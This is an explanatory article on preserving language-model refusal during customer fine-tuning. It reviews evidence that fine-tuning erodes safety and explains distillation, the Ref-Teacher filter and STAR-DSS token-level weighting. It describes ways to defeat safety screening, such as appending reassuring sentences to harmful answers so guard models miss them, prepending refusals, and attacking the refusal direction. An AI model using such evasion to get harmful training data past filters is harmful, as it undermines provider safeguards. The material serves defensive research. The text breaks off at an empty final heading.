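# Using an aligned teacher model to preserve refusal during customer fine-tuning

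## How customer fine-tuning erodes refusal, and what distillation is

Customer fine-tuning is further training of a company's language model on data that a customer supplies. A bank might upload a few thousand past support conversations and get back a model that answers in the bank's format and vocabulary. The original model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and to answer ordinary questions. Fine-tuning can make it stop refusing, sometimes even when the customer's data contain nothing harmful. Some remedies use distillation, in which the outputs of one model (the teacher) serve as training targets for another (the student). Here the teacher is a model that still refuses harmful requests, and the student learns from it while learning the customer's task.

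### What a fine-tuning service does

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical process, in which the customer builds a file of prompts with the desired answers, uploads it, starts a training job, and evaluates the resulting model. Ten examples are enough to start a job. During the job, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the supplied answers more probable.

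Researchers call this arrangement "finetuning-as-a-service". Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) describe the usual order of events in *Unforgotten Safety*. The provider starts with a base model, which is pretrained but has had no safety training, and trains it on harmful prompts paired with refusals, often together with harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. The provider then fine-tunes the resulting aligned model on the customer's examples and hosts it. The provider controls the safety training and the fine-tuning procedure, but the customer controls the fine-tuning data. Some share of those data, called the poison ratio p, may pair harmful prompts with harmful answers, and the provider does not know p in advance, as Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*. A provider that wants to preserve refusal therefore has to work mainly through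 the procedure, for example by adding a teacher model.

### What providers offer and disclose

OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023, and within eight months thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). OpenAI is now closing the service. According to its *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new training jobs from everyone else on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

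Other companies are still expanding their fine-tuning services. Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Microsoft (2026) was adding regions and features to its service in April. In December 2025, Amazon launched a product that lets customers mix their data with Amazon's own training data, described in AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). There is also an active market for tuning open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In Observer's *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026), Lin Qiao, co-founder of the tuning platform Fireworks AI, describes customers who retune weekly, daily or every few hours. Each round can weaken refusal further, even when the data is harmless. The cloud company Crusoe gives customers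 the tuned weights, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). Once the model runs elsewhere, filters on the provider's servers can't block harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

The disclosed safety measures are mostly checks before and after training. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an undated Microsoft page from the GPT-4o generation of models, Microsoft screens the customer's file and fails the job if it finds violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. It then simulates conversations with the tuned model and withholds the model if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice and self-harm instructions, and blocks deployment if too many examples in any category fail. These checks catch a damaged model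 but don't repair it, so a customer with innocent data whose model fails has to work out what to add and train again.

Amazon goes further by intervening in the training itself. *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a category of "responsible AI" examples that customers can mix in with their own. In the sample configuration for the first-generation Nova text models, customer data make up half the mix and this category is 1% of the other half, so about one training example in 200 concerns safety. Amazon also sells access to checkpoints from before safety training, where any refusal has to come from what the customer mixes in. It also applies what it calls a "robust adaptation method" to limit changes to the model's protections, but doesn't explain the method.

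None of these accounts of safety measures mentions a safety teacher, but that is weak evidence about what the companies do internally, since Amazon's unnamed method could be almost anything. When providers write about distillation, they mean transferring skill from a larger model to a smaller one. OpenAI presents it as a way to make a small model perform like a larger, costlier one on a particular task, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* likewise describes a larger teacher and a smaller student. A safety teacher, by contrast, need not be larger or more skilled than its student, and is often a frozen copy of the aligned model from before customer fine-tuning.

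### Why refusal goes

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2024), by researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM, provided early evidence that fine-tuning can erode refusal. Its main commercial target was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief (2024), fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples, for less than $0.20 in fees, was enough to override many of the model's guardrails. Ten is also the minimum number of examples OpenAI accepts in a fine-tuning file.

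The tuned model helped with bombs and malware, although the training examples covered neither. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had broadly removed the guardrails and exposed behaviour the model already had, rather than teaching it anything new. They then tried examples that contained no explicit harm and made the model more responsive to its user. Moderation tools did not flag these examples, and between 10 and 100 of them were also enough to remove the guardrails.

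Similar results followed quickly, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarizes several. Yang and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with 100 malicious examples without reducing its other abilities, and Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's with 340. Bowen and colleagues found that a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset also damaged safeguards.

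Ham and colleagues measured how harmful answers increase with the share of harmful examples in the customer's data. They trained Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on between 1,000 and 10,000 safety examples, and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 customer examples, a mixture of grade-school maths problems and harmful prompts with harmful answers. The figures are the percentage of harmful test prompts that the finished model answered harmfully.

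| Safety examples seen first | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 48.1 | 78.2 | 79.8 |
| 5,000 | 3.3 | 22.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |

More safety training beforehand helps a good deal when a tenth of the data is harmful, but hardly at all when half is. Accuracy on the maths problems barely changes. In the row with 1,000 safety examples, it is 42.8% with clean data and 42.7% when half the data is harmful, so a customer who tracked only the score on the intended task would see nothing wrong.

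Safety training makes refusal the probable continuation of a harmful prompt, and fine-tuning on harmful examples makes compliance the probable continuation instead. Harmless data need a different explanation, because a maths problem with a correct solution contradicts nothing in the safety data. Alssum and colleagues attribute this loss of refusal to catastrophic forgetting, the long-known tendency of neural networks to lose an old task while learning a new one. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the model's error on the customer's examples. That error doesn't measure whether the model still refuses bomb requests, so if some weights that support refusal are also useful for maths, training can change them. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, the harmful-response rate of LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B rose after fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, film-review sentiment and code, and rose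 further once the mix included harmful examples.

Forgetting describes the pattern better than it explains why refusal in particular is so easy to lose. Refusal may also be vulnerable because nearly every example in a typical customer's file shows a prompt followed by a cooperative answer. That would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that examples of mere responsiveness were enough to weaken refusal. Both explanations suggest the same kind of repair, which is to make the quantity that training minimises depend on refusal again.

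### Labels, logits and the teacher's signal

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher T flattens them, so unlikely tokens count more in the comparison between two models.

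Training needs a target for each position. A hard label is the single correct next token, taken from a written example. A soft label is the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens. To train on soft labels one needs a measure of how far the student's distribution Q lies from the teacher's distribution P, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

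It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Suppose the student is about to write the first token of its reply to a harmful prompt. "I" will probably begin a refusal ("I can't help with that"), and "Sure" will probably begin a harmful answer. Training on the customer's data has already made the student more likely to write "Sure". The last two rows of the table give the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each of the student's logits rises.

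| | "I" | "Sure" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Student's probabilities | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gradient with the soft label | −0.60 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| Gradient with the hard label "I" | −0.70 | +0.60 | +0.10 |

The divergence from teacher to student is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10), which comes to 0.989 − 0.124 − 0.035, or about 0.83 nats. Swapping teacher and student raises it to about 1.23 nats, because the formula then gives the most weight to the token "Sure", which has a probability of 0.60 under the student but only 0.05 under the teacher.

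At T = 1, the gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the target's. Training moves the logits against the gradient, so in both cases the logit for "I" rises and the logit for "Sure" falls. A hard label sets the target to 1 for "I" and 0 for every other token, so it pushes the logits slightly harder.

On this one token, a teacher and an ordinary written refusal have almost the same effect on the student at first. Once the student's probabilities reach 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the soft label's gradient is zero, while the hard label's is still −0.10, +0.05 and +0.05 and keeps moving the student towards complete certainty. The soft label also preserves the relative probabilities the teacher gives to the other tokens, such as "Sorry", which can also open a refusal. Ham and colleagues argue, following older work on distillation, that this richer signal makes training smoother when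 a model has two objectives at once. However, the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher had put 0.60 on "Sure", the loss would have moved the student towards that probability too.

Raising the temperature to 2 changes the teacher's probabilities from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, if we treat "everything else" as a single token. The ranking stays the same, but the student gets more training signal about the alternatives.

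In the simplest designs, the training loss is the sum of the student's error on the customer's examples and a weighted measure of its distance from the teacher. A large weight protects refusal but may slow learning of the customer's task, and a small weight does the reverse. Each term produces its own gradient over the model's parameters, and the two gradients can point in opposing directions, which researchers call gradient conflict. Their cosine similarity is then negative, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

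What the student learns also depends on whose text the teacher scores. If the teacher scores stored refusals, the student learns to continue refusals that somebody else began, but in deployment it continues its own words. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer first, and the teacher then supplies its probabilities at every position in that answer. If the student opens with "Sure", it gets a signal about what should follow, which it can't get from stored refusals because they contain no such openings. The drawback is that the student has to generate text throughout training.

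Many of these methods train only a small part of the model, through LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have width 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. AWS recommends LoRA for customers with little data. LoRA does not by itself keep a model safe. Alssum and colleagues cite work by Lermen and colleagues in which malicious fine-tuning through LoRA also eroded safety.

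The last piece of vocabulary concerns the inside of the model. While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in the space of those activations, and that erasing this direction stops a model from refusing. To find it, one averages the activations over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones and subtracts. In the notation of Ham and colleagues, who call the result the "refusal feature", with fˡ(x) for the activation at layer l on the last token of prompt x:

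Rˡ = (1/N_harmful) Σ fˡ(x_harmful) − (1/N_harmless) Σ fˡ(x_harmless)

A new prompt whose activation has a high cosine similarity with Rˡ is probably harmful. The same calculation is therefore useful for sorting a customer's prompts as well as for studying a model's behaviour.

### How to judge a remedy

Papers usually call the harmful-response rate the "harmful score" or "attack success rate", and they report it first. It is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. A model can get a perfect rate of zero by refusing every prompt, but then its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test prompts that it refuses, is 100%, and its task accuracy, the score on the customer's task after fine-tuning, is zero.

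Alssum and colleagues write that an aligned model should refuse harmful prompts and comply with safe ones. But their formal condition requires only safe outputs on a set of prompts that are unsafe or need care, so a model that refuses everything would meet it.

A less extreme version of the problem appeared when Ham and colleagues tested LDIFS, an earlier defence that limits how far the model drifts during fine-tuning. Averaged over four poison ratios, LDIFS reduced the harmful-response rate from 36.8% under ordinary fine-tuning to 6.7%. It also reduced accuracy on the maths problems from 39.3% to 16.4%, so the customer would have paid for a model that had barely learned the task.

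Task accuracy doesn't measure over-refusal either. Maths problems don't resemble harmful requests, so a model could still solve them while refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer process or which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Only a test with harmless prompts that sound harmful would reveal this, and the main results table of Ham and colleagues, for example, doesn't include one.

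Figures from different studies can't be compared directly, because the test prompts and the judges that decide what counts as harmful both vary. A rate of 5% in one paper may be no better than 10% in another. The models are also small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters in Alssum and colleagues' study and 7 to 9 billion in Ham and colleagues'. All are open models, trained without the screening that a commercial service applies to training jobs.

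## Ref-Teacher: training a teacher that refuses and filters

In June 2025, Ham and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, published a design in which the teacher sorts the customer's examples so that the provider can leave out the harmful ones, and also supplies soft refusal labels while the student learns from the rest. They first called the teacher ReFT, for "Refusal-Feature-based Teacher", and renamed it Ref-Teacher when they revised the paper.

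The customer receives only the student, which starts from the same base model as the teacher and is trained later. The teacher's training doesn't depend on customer data, so a provider could train one teacher for each base model and use it for every fine-tuning job on that model.

An ordinary aligned model already refuses harmful prompts, but its refusal direction doesn't separate them from harmless ones sharply enough to make it a good filter. When Ham and colleagues sorted prompts by their similarity to the refusal direction in Llama3-8B-Instruct, Meta's aligned version of Llama3-8B, they got 94.4% right. At that rate, sorting 1,000 examples would produce 56 mistakes. They therefore trained a teacher whose internal activations separate harmful and harmless prompts much more sharply.

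### The data and the loss

The teacher starts as a base model and learns from 10,000 examples. Half are harmful prompts paired with refusals, drawn from BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and answers labelled for harm. The other half are harmless instructions paired with helpful answers, drawn from Alpaca, Stanford's dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. Without the harmless half, the teacher could learn to refuse everything, and there would be no harmless prompts to compare with the harmful ones when calculating a refusal direction.

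Ordinary safety training on these examples would minimise only the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(p) over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct one. If the model gives 0.30 to the "I" that opens a refusal, that token adds 1.20 to the loss. At 0.90 it adds only 0.11. Ham and colleagues add a second term:

L = L_cross-entropy + λ · L_separation

The second term concerns the prompt alone. For each prompt xᵢ, the training program calculates the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation at a chosen layer l and the refusal direction:

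sᵢ = cos(fˡ(xᵢ), Rˡ)

The target for sᵢ is 1 if the prompt is harmful and −1 if it is harmless, and the penalty shrinks as sᵢ approaches its target. The weight λ sets how much this penalty matters relative to learning to write the right answers.

An example with activations of two numbers shows why the separation needs to be improved. Suppose harmful prompts average (3, 4) and harmless ones (1, 4). The refusal direction is the difference, (2, 0). A harmful prompt at (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.60 with this direction, and a harmless prompt at (1, 4) has 0.24. Both are positive because the groups share a large component (the 4) that is unrelated to harm. Real prompts also scatter around their averages, so some would land on the wrong side of any threshold between 0.24 and 0.60.

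Training with the second term would shrink the shared component and move the groups apart, perhaps to (5, 0) and (−5, 0). The difference would then be (10, 0), and the similarities would be 1 and −1. The filter would misclassify only prompts that were far from their own group.

### The algorithm

The refusal direction comes from the model's activations, and training changes those activations. The algorithm therefore alternates between training the model and recalculating the direction:

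1. Start with the base model and no refusal direction. Train on the 10,000 examples with cross-entropy alone.
2. After a set interval, calculate the first refusal direction from the current model's activations at layer l.
3. Switch on the second term. For each new batch of examples, calculate both terms and change the weights to reduce their sum.
4. At regular intervals, recalculate the direction from the current model and continue training with the new one.
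5. When training ends, keep the model and its refusal direction, because the filter needs both.

The second term is off during the first interval because there is no direction to compare prompts with. A provider could calculate one from the base model, but that model has had no refusal training, and in one test described below its direction misses more than three quarters of the harmful prompts. Pushing prompts towards or away from such a direction might reinforce a poor separation. Ordinary safety training during the first interval teaches the model to refuse to some extent, and the second term then sharpens the corresponding direction.

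The program has to recalculate the direction because an old one gradually stops matching the difference between the two groups' current averages. Recalculating too rarely would push prompts in an outdated direction, while doing so very often would keep shifting the target. Ham and colleagues treat the interval between recalculations as a setting to tune, along with λ and the choice of layer.

In effect, this procedure trains a classifier inside the teacher. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction in models that others had already trained, whereas here the loss directly trains the model to arrange prompts along such a direction. A trained classifier can be very accurate on prompts like those it learned from and much less accurate on others.

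### How the filter works

Before the student learns from a customer's example, the teacher processes the prompt and the program calculates its similarity with the refusal direction. The example then gets a weight:

ωᵢ = 0 if cos(fˡ(xᵢ), Rˡ) > τ, and ωᵢ = 1 otherwise

Here τ is the threshold. Training multiplies the student's error on each customer example by ωᵢ, so an example with weight 0 has no effect. The calculation takes little compute because the teacher only processes the prompt and doesn't write an answer.

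The filter removes individual examples and lets the job continue with the rest, whereas Microsoft's screen fails the whole job if it finds content above the set severity. Removing examples is better for a customer with a few bad examples in a large file, but how much better depends on how many good examples the filter also removes.

### How well the teacher separates prompts

In the first version of the paper, the refusal direction sorted 82.4% of prompts correctly in the base model Llama3-8B, 94.4% in Llama3-8B-Instruct and 99.8% in the trained teacher. A more detailed test shows where the improvement came from. Ham and colleagues took 500 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 500 harmless ones from each of three datasets that stand in for customers' tasks: grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), film reviews (SST2) and news articles (AG News). For each model and dataset, they chose the threshold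 that gave the highest total accuracy. The figures for this test are the percentage of harmful prompts that fell on the correct side of the threshold.

| Model | Against maths problems | Against film reviews | Against news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 95.6 | 22.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 98.2 | 89.6 | 99.8 |
| Trained teacher | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

At least 99.2% of the harmless prompts were classified correctly in every case, so almost all of the gain came from catching more harmful ones. The base model did worst at telling harmful prompts from film reviews, missing 387 of the 500 harmful prompts.

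The thresholds show that the second loss term worked as intended. For the teacher, the best threshold for separating harmful prompts from maths problems was 0.965, and 499 of the 500 harmful prompts scored above it. All 500 film reviews scored below −0.920, and all 500 news articles scored below −0.990. These scores are almost exactly what the loss was training the teacher to produce. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the best thresholds were between 0.010 and 0.095, which means that the harmful and harmless prompts met near the middle of the scale.

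Maths problems separated less cleanly from harmful prompts. Four of the 500 scored above 0.965, so a similarity close to 1 does not guarantee that a prompt is harmful.

This test gives the filter an unrealistic advantage, because choosing the best threshold for a dataset requires knowing which of its prompts are harmful. A provider doesn't know that about a new customer's file. Accuracy measured during actual fine-tuning better indicates what a customer would experience.

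### What the filter costs a customer

Ham and colleagues measured the filter's accuracy while fine-tuning students on the same three datasets and on AlpacaEval, a varied collection of general instructions. The table applies their percentages to a file of 1,000 examples with p = 0.1, so 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless.

| Customer's data | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts kept | Harmless examples lost, of 900 |
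|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100.00% | 97.70% | about 21 |
| SST2 | 99.91% | 95.30% | about 42 |
| AG News | 99.91% | 99.86% | about 1 |
| AlpacaEval | 99.90% | 77.04% | about 207 |

The filter catches nearly all harmful prompts of this kind. It leaves no harmful examples in the file with GSM8K, and an expected 0.1 or so per file with the other three datasets, or about one harmful example in every ten files.

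The share of harmless data that the filter removes varies far more. A customer with maths problems or news articles would lose very little, but one with general instructions would lose nearly a quarter. In the AlpacaEval case, the filter removes about 307 examples, two thirds of them harmless.

The balance is worse when less of a customer's data is harmful. If only 10 of the 1,000 examples were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the filter would remove about 227 harmless AlpacaEval examples to catch those 10. With a clean file, it would remove about 230. A provider therefore couldn't treat a large number of removals as evidence that a customer had uploaded harmful data.

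The poor result on AlpacaEval also casts some doubt on the excellent results elsewhere. Maths problems, film reviews and news articles each have a recognisable form that differs from that of the questions in BeaverTails, so a classifier could do well by telling the forms apart, even if it were poor at identifying harmful requests. General instructions look much more like harmful questions, so the classifier has to rely on content. The teacher made many more mistakes on them, even though its own harmless training examples were also general instructions. This doesn't prove that form explains the difference, but it makes AlpacaEval the most informative of the four tests for a provider whose customers are building chat assistants.

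The harmless examples that the filter drops will also probably be mostly those that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose or a system administrator's question about malware. None of the four datasets comes from medicine or computer security, where such prompts are common. Customers in those fields might lose the examples they most need, which could reduce task accuracy. The student would also lose a chance to learn that it should answer these prompts, which could increase over-refusal.

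Raising the threshold τ would keep more harmless examples. Since nearly all the BeaverTails prompts scored above 0.965, a provider could set τ quite high and still catch harmful prompts like those. But other kinds of harmful prompt may score lower and be missed.

### Unfamiliar harmful prompts

The harmful prompts in these tests and the teacher's harmful training examples all came from BeaverTails. Ham and colleagues used separate subsets for training the teacher, building the customers' files and testing the finished students, so the teacher had not seen the test prompts. But prompts from a single dataset share a style and a range of topics, and a real customer's harmful examples might differ in both.

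The revised paper therefore tests the teacher on harmful prompts from other sources. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The teacher's F1 scores range from 79.8 to 93.4 out of 100. F1 doesn't show how many of the mistakes are missed harmful prompts and how many are harmless prompts wrongly flagged. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 79.8 would mean that the teacher missed about one harmful prompt in five. In a file with 100 harmful examples, about 20 would remain, compared with none or almost none in the BeaverTails tests, and the student would train on data that was still about 2% harmful.

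On one of the sets, the teacher scored lower than LLaMAGuard, Meta's model for classifying unsafe content. A provider that wanted only a filter would therefore have little reason to train a teacher. But the method already needs a teacher to supply refusal labels, so using it as a filter too takes almost no extra work. A provider could also run both models and drop any example that either one flags, though it would then lose the harmless examples that each flags by mistake.

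### What the filter can miss

The filter depends only on the prompt, because it uses the activation on the prompt's last token. An example with a harmless-looking prompt therefore passes even if its answer is harmful. The filter also drops harmful prompts paired with well-written refusals, which a customer might include to teach the model how the company declines requests. A filter that also considered the answers could tell these cases apart. Another method, STAR-DSS, judges answers piece by piece.

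Ham and colleagues also acknowledge that an attack designed to disrupt the teacher's refusal direction could defeat the filter. The filter judges each prompt by a single number, so an attacker who could lower that number while keeping the request harmful would get the example into training. The provider keeps the teacher, which should make such an attack harder to develop. The near-perfect figures do not measure security against attacks, because the BeaverTails prompts used to produce them were not written to deceive this filter.

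Harmful training data can pass screening. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) found examples that induce misaligned behaviour in a dataset that passes OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that data that degrade safety often look benign. Ref-Teacher uses a different filter, so these findings don't show how often that filter would fail, but they do make it unwise to rely on any filter alone. In Ham and colleagues' design, the teacher's refusal labels have to counteract any harmful examples the filter misses.

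## STAR-DSS: choosing token by token when to follow the aligned model

Ref-Teacher's filter keeps or drops a whole customer example based on its prompt. STAR-DSS also considers the answer. At each point in the answer, it sets how strongly the student imitates the customer's text and how closely the student follows the original aligned model. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Georgia Tech, IBM Research and Meta, describe the method in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*. The teacher is a frozen copy of the aligned model, and the student starts as an identical copy, so the provider doesn't have to train a teacher or supply safety data.

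### Why dropping whole examples can fail

Peng and colleagues begin with a simple filter in which a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, checks each prompt and answer. The provider then fine-tunes on the examples that pass. They object that one answer can contain both safe and unsafe parts. If the filter keeps such an answer, the student learns from the unsafe part, and if it drops the answer, the customer loses the rest.

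A mixed answer can also cause the guard to miss harmful content. IBM's Granite Guardian-3.1-2B missed only 3% of the examples in PureBad, a set of explicitly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. When Peng and colleagues ended every answer with a two-sentence claim that it contained nothing harmful, the guard missed 34%. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the examples that passed the guard. The model responded harmfully to 20.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when trained on examples without the added sentences, and to 85.2% when trained on examples with them.

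Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, studied where in an answer fine-tuning makes a model less safe. They compared a fine-tuned model's predictions with those of its safe starting model and of a model deliberately trained on harmful data. The largest shifts towards the harmful model came in the first few tokens, where an answer starts to refuse or comply, but some shifts came later. Excluding the first five tokens of every answer from training made the model safer but less useful, because those tokens also carry information about the customer's task.

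### Scoring a partial answer

A guard model normally gives one verdict on a finished answer. STAR-DSS runs the guard on the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer, then on a slightly longer piece, and so on to the end. Each time, it turns the guard's logits for the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe" into a score:

V_safe(x, y₁:ₜ) = exp(z_safe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

Here x is the prompt, y₁:ₜ is the first t tokens of the answer, and z_safe and z_unsafe are the logits for "safe" and "unsafe". The score is 0.5 when the logits are equal and about 0.95 when z_safe is 3 higher than z_unsafe.

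Each score depends only on the text up to that point, so a reassuring sentence at the end can't raise the scores of the harmful sentences before it. On PureBad, the average score stays near 0 throughout the answer. With the two misleading sentences added, it rises sharply only near the end.

### The loss

STAR-DSS divides the answer into chunks and gives every token in a chunk the same score:

L = Σₖ Σₜ [ V_safe(x, y₁:ₖₘ) · L_CE(yₜ) + (1 − V_safe(x, y₁:ₖₘ)) · λ_KL · L_KL ]

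L_KL = KL( π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁:ₜ₋₁) ‖ π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁:ₜ₋₁) )

- M (written as a small m in the subscript) is the number of tokens in a chunk, and T is the number in the whole answer.
- k numbers the chunks from 1 to K, where K is T/M rounded up.
- t numbers the tokens within chunk k, from (k − 1)M + 1 to kM, or to T if the answer ends first.
- V_safe(x, y₁:ₖₘ) is the guard's score for the answer up to the end of chunk k.
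- L_CE(yₜ) is the cross-entropy on the customer's token yₜ, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
- π_θ is the student's probability distribution over the next token, and π_ref is the aligned model's.
- λ_KL sets the overall strength of the KL term.

The student comes first in this KL divergence, so the penalty is largest when the student gives high probability to a token that has low probability under the aligned model.

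Suppose a customer's example asks how to track a partner secretly, and the answer begins with a refusal but then complies. The table treats each word as one token and uses M = 5 and λ_KL = 0.5, the settings in most of Peng and colleagues' experiments. The guard scores are invented for illustration. The last column shows where a word's probability would settle if training continued on that position alone, assuming the aligned model gives the word a probability of 2%.

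| Customer's answer | Guard score (invented) | Weight on customer's words | Weight on KL term | Final probability of a 2% word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't help you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.025 | almost 100% |
| "Actually, first borrow their phone" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | about 39% |
| "and secretly install tracking software" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 | about 8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning would push the probability towards 100% in all three rows. With STAR-DSS, the customer's words dominate in the first row and the KL term in the third. In the second row the customer's words still have the larger weight, because at λ_KL = 0.5 the KL term outweighs them only when the score is below one third. If the guard's score drops too late in a harmful turn, the student would therefore learn some of that turn.

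At the start of training, the student and the aligned model are identical, so the KL term and its gradient are zero. A low score then protects the student only by reducing the weight of the customer's tokens in the loss. The KL term takes effect once the student has drifted from the aligned model.

### Results against whole-example filtering

Most of the experiments use the aligned model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with Granite Guardian-3.1-2B as the guard for both methods. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts. The starting model's rate is 24.6%.

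| Customer's data | Safety data added | Ordinary fine-tuning | Whole-example filter | STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad only (p = 1) | No | 95.2 | 43.6 | 27.9 |
| Maths problems, p = 0.05 | No | 94.9 | 58.2 | 14.6 |
| PureBad only (p = 1) | Yes | 53.6 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Maths problems, p = 0.1 | Yes | 26.1 | 16.7 | 13.9 |

STAR-DSS has its largest advantage when the data is mostly harmless and there is no safety data. In that setting it also has the highest accuracy on the maths problems, at 36.4%, compared with 34.7% for the filter and 33.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. With safety data, STAR-DSS leads the filter by less than 3 points on HEx-PHI and is slightly less accurate on maths, at 35.1% against 35.6%. A provider that did its own safety training presumably has safety data, so STAR-DSS may matter more to a tuning platform that hosts other companies' models and has none.

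Peng and colleagues summarise the result in the first row as a 20.41% improvement over the filter. That figure is the average of the relative gains in the share of safe answers on two test sets. In percentage points, the gains are 15.8 on HEx-PHI and 10.2 on AdvBench.

The case for scoring tokens is stronger when the customer's answers are deceptive. When every harmful answer ended with the two misleading sentences, the HEx-PHI rate was 96.4% after filtering and 29.1% with STAR-DSS. Peng and colleagues also put a refusal in front of each harmful answer. The rate then rose to 94.2% with Deep Token, an earlier method that keeps mainly the first five tokens close to the aligned model, and was 21.8% with STAR-DSS. But these additions targeted the older defences, and an attacker who knew about STAR-DSS would try to mislead the guard early in the answer and keep misleading it.

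A coarser score than STAR-DSS's token-level one can work well for plainly harmful examples. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) also balances imitation against a KL term, but uses one risk score for a whole example or batch. After training on 300 harmful examples, its five models had harmful-response rates between 1.7% and 9.1%, compared with about 97% after ordinary fine-tuning. ROPD, described in a later section, also decides example by example, but chooses between two teachers.

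### How much the guard matters

Peng and colleagues write that STAR-DSS's safety depends on how often the guard misses harmful text. Their comparison, which used PureBad as the customer's data and included no safety data, doesn't show this.

| Guard | Harmful PureBad examples missed | HEx-PHI rate with STAR-DSS | AdvBench rate with STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 27.9% | 10.6% |
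| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3% | 27.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15% | 30.9% | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 24.6% | 9.8% |

The guard with the most misses gave the best result. The filter was much more sensitive to the choice of guard, and its AdvBench rate rose from 20.8% with the smaller Granite Guardian to 43.7% with Llama Guard-3-8B. One likely reason is that a filter turns the guard's score into a yes or no, so an example that narrowly passes gets full weight, while STAR-DSS still reduces its influence. Neither method would correct for a guard that is confidently wrong.

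The paper also proves a bound on the student's harmfulness:

Harm(π_θ) ≤ Harm(π_ref) + √(2ε_KL) + δ_chunk(M)

Harm is the probability of a harmful answer, ε_KL is the average KL divergence between the student and the aligned model over whole answers, and δ_chunk(M) is the guard's worst-case miss rate on harmful chunks of length M. The bound offers little practical assurance. Once ε_KL reaches half a nat, the middle term reaches 1, so the bound holds for any probability of harm. One step of the proof establishes the inequality without the guard's miss rate, so the last term only loosens the bound. ε_KL is also measured over answers the student writes, whereas training measures the divergence on the customer's answers.

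### How much the teacher contributes

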